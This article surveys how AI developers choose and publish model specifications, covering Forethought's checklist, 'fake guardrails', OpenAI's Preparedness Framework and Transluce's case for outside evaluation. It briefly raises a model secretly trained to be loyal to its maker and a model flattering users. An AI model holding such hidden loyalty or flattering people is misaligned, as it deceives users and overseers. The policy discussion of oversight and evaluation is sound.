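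Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers practise on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, so they can check whether a method helps non-experts reach the right answer. A team could also reserve part of its budget for severe risks that have no usable test, so that these risks don't have to compete with easily measured targets for funding.

### What outsiders can check and what trains well

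Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. Forethought offers a checklist of four groups of questions for deciding what to include.

| Group | Main question |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Would the behaviour make models more beneficial to users or the public? |
| Accountability | Would publishing it make it easier for outsiders to evaluate the model and the company? |
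| Coordination | Would publishing it help society agree on a standard for AI and defend it? |
| Trainability | Can a model learn to do it well without bad side effects? |

These criteria often conflict, since the qualities that are easiest to check are not necessarily the most useful. An outsider can easily check whether a model ever helps with a forbidden task, but it is much harder to say what honesty or courage requires in a particular case. Forethought suggests asking whether two people who read the same specification would largely agree on which behaviour complies with it.

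The criteria for wording a specification can also conflict. Researchers learn most about the effects of training when a company publishes the text it trains on, but that text may not be the clearest for readers. A specification could solve this by putting the training text and a plain version of the rules in separate sections.

A behaviour that is useful in one role can be harmful in another. A model with a strong drive to do good might be a biased journalist or negotiator, since those jobs require neutrality. The developer could let users switch the drive off, but some of it might remain.

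Some harms are beyond the model's control. A model usually can't tell whether a user will send a harmless-looking message to one person or a million, so a rule against spam may reassure readers without preventing much. Forethought calls such a rule a "fake guardrail". The developer should address these harms through company policy or restrictions on use.

The checklist can also justify including a behaviour with no headroom. For example, a model probably has no secret loyalty to its maker unless someone trains it to have one. But a public promise not to train in such loyalty puts an employee who discovers it happening in a stronger position to report it.

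### Who decides which harms count?

Forethought does not assign weights to its four groups, and more data alone can't determine them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk was mostly factual, while disagreement about who is responsible for addressing it was mostly about values. The survey also left out how easy each risk is to reduce, so its ranking does not show what to work on first.

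Developers currently make most of these choices. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that ruined a million friendships would not meet that definition, though OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

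The law increasingly limits this freedom. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code.

*Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from Transluce, argues that outside evaluators should have a larger role because developers' own reports rarely contain enough information to hold developers to account. It proposes that experts in fields such as mental health should help build tests, and that evaluation data should be open so that the public can identify missing behaviours and challenge misleading results.

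This would give affected users more say than they have now, but few people have the time or skill to study test data. Asking users which replies they prefer isn't enough either, because they may prefer flattery. It would also leave out people who are harmed without using the chatbot, such as the partner of someone who asks for advice about a quarrel. A developer could ask both groups which harms matter most to them and leave measuring those harms to evaluators. It could also publish the thresholds or weights it chose and explain why.
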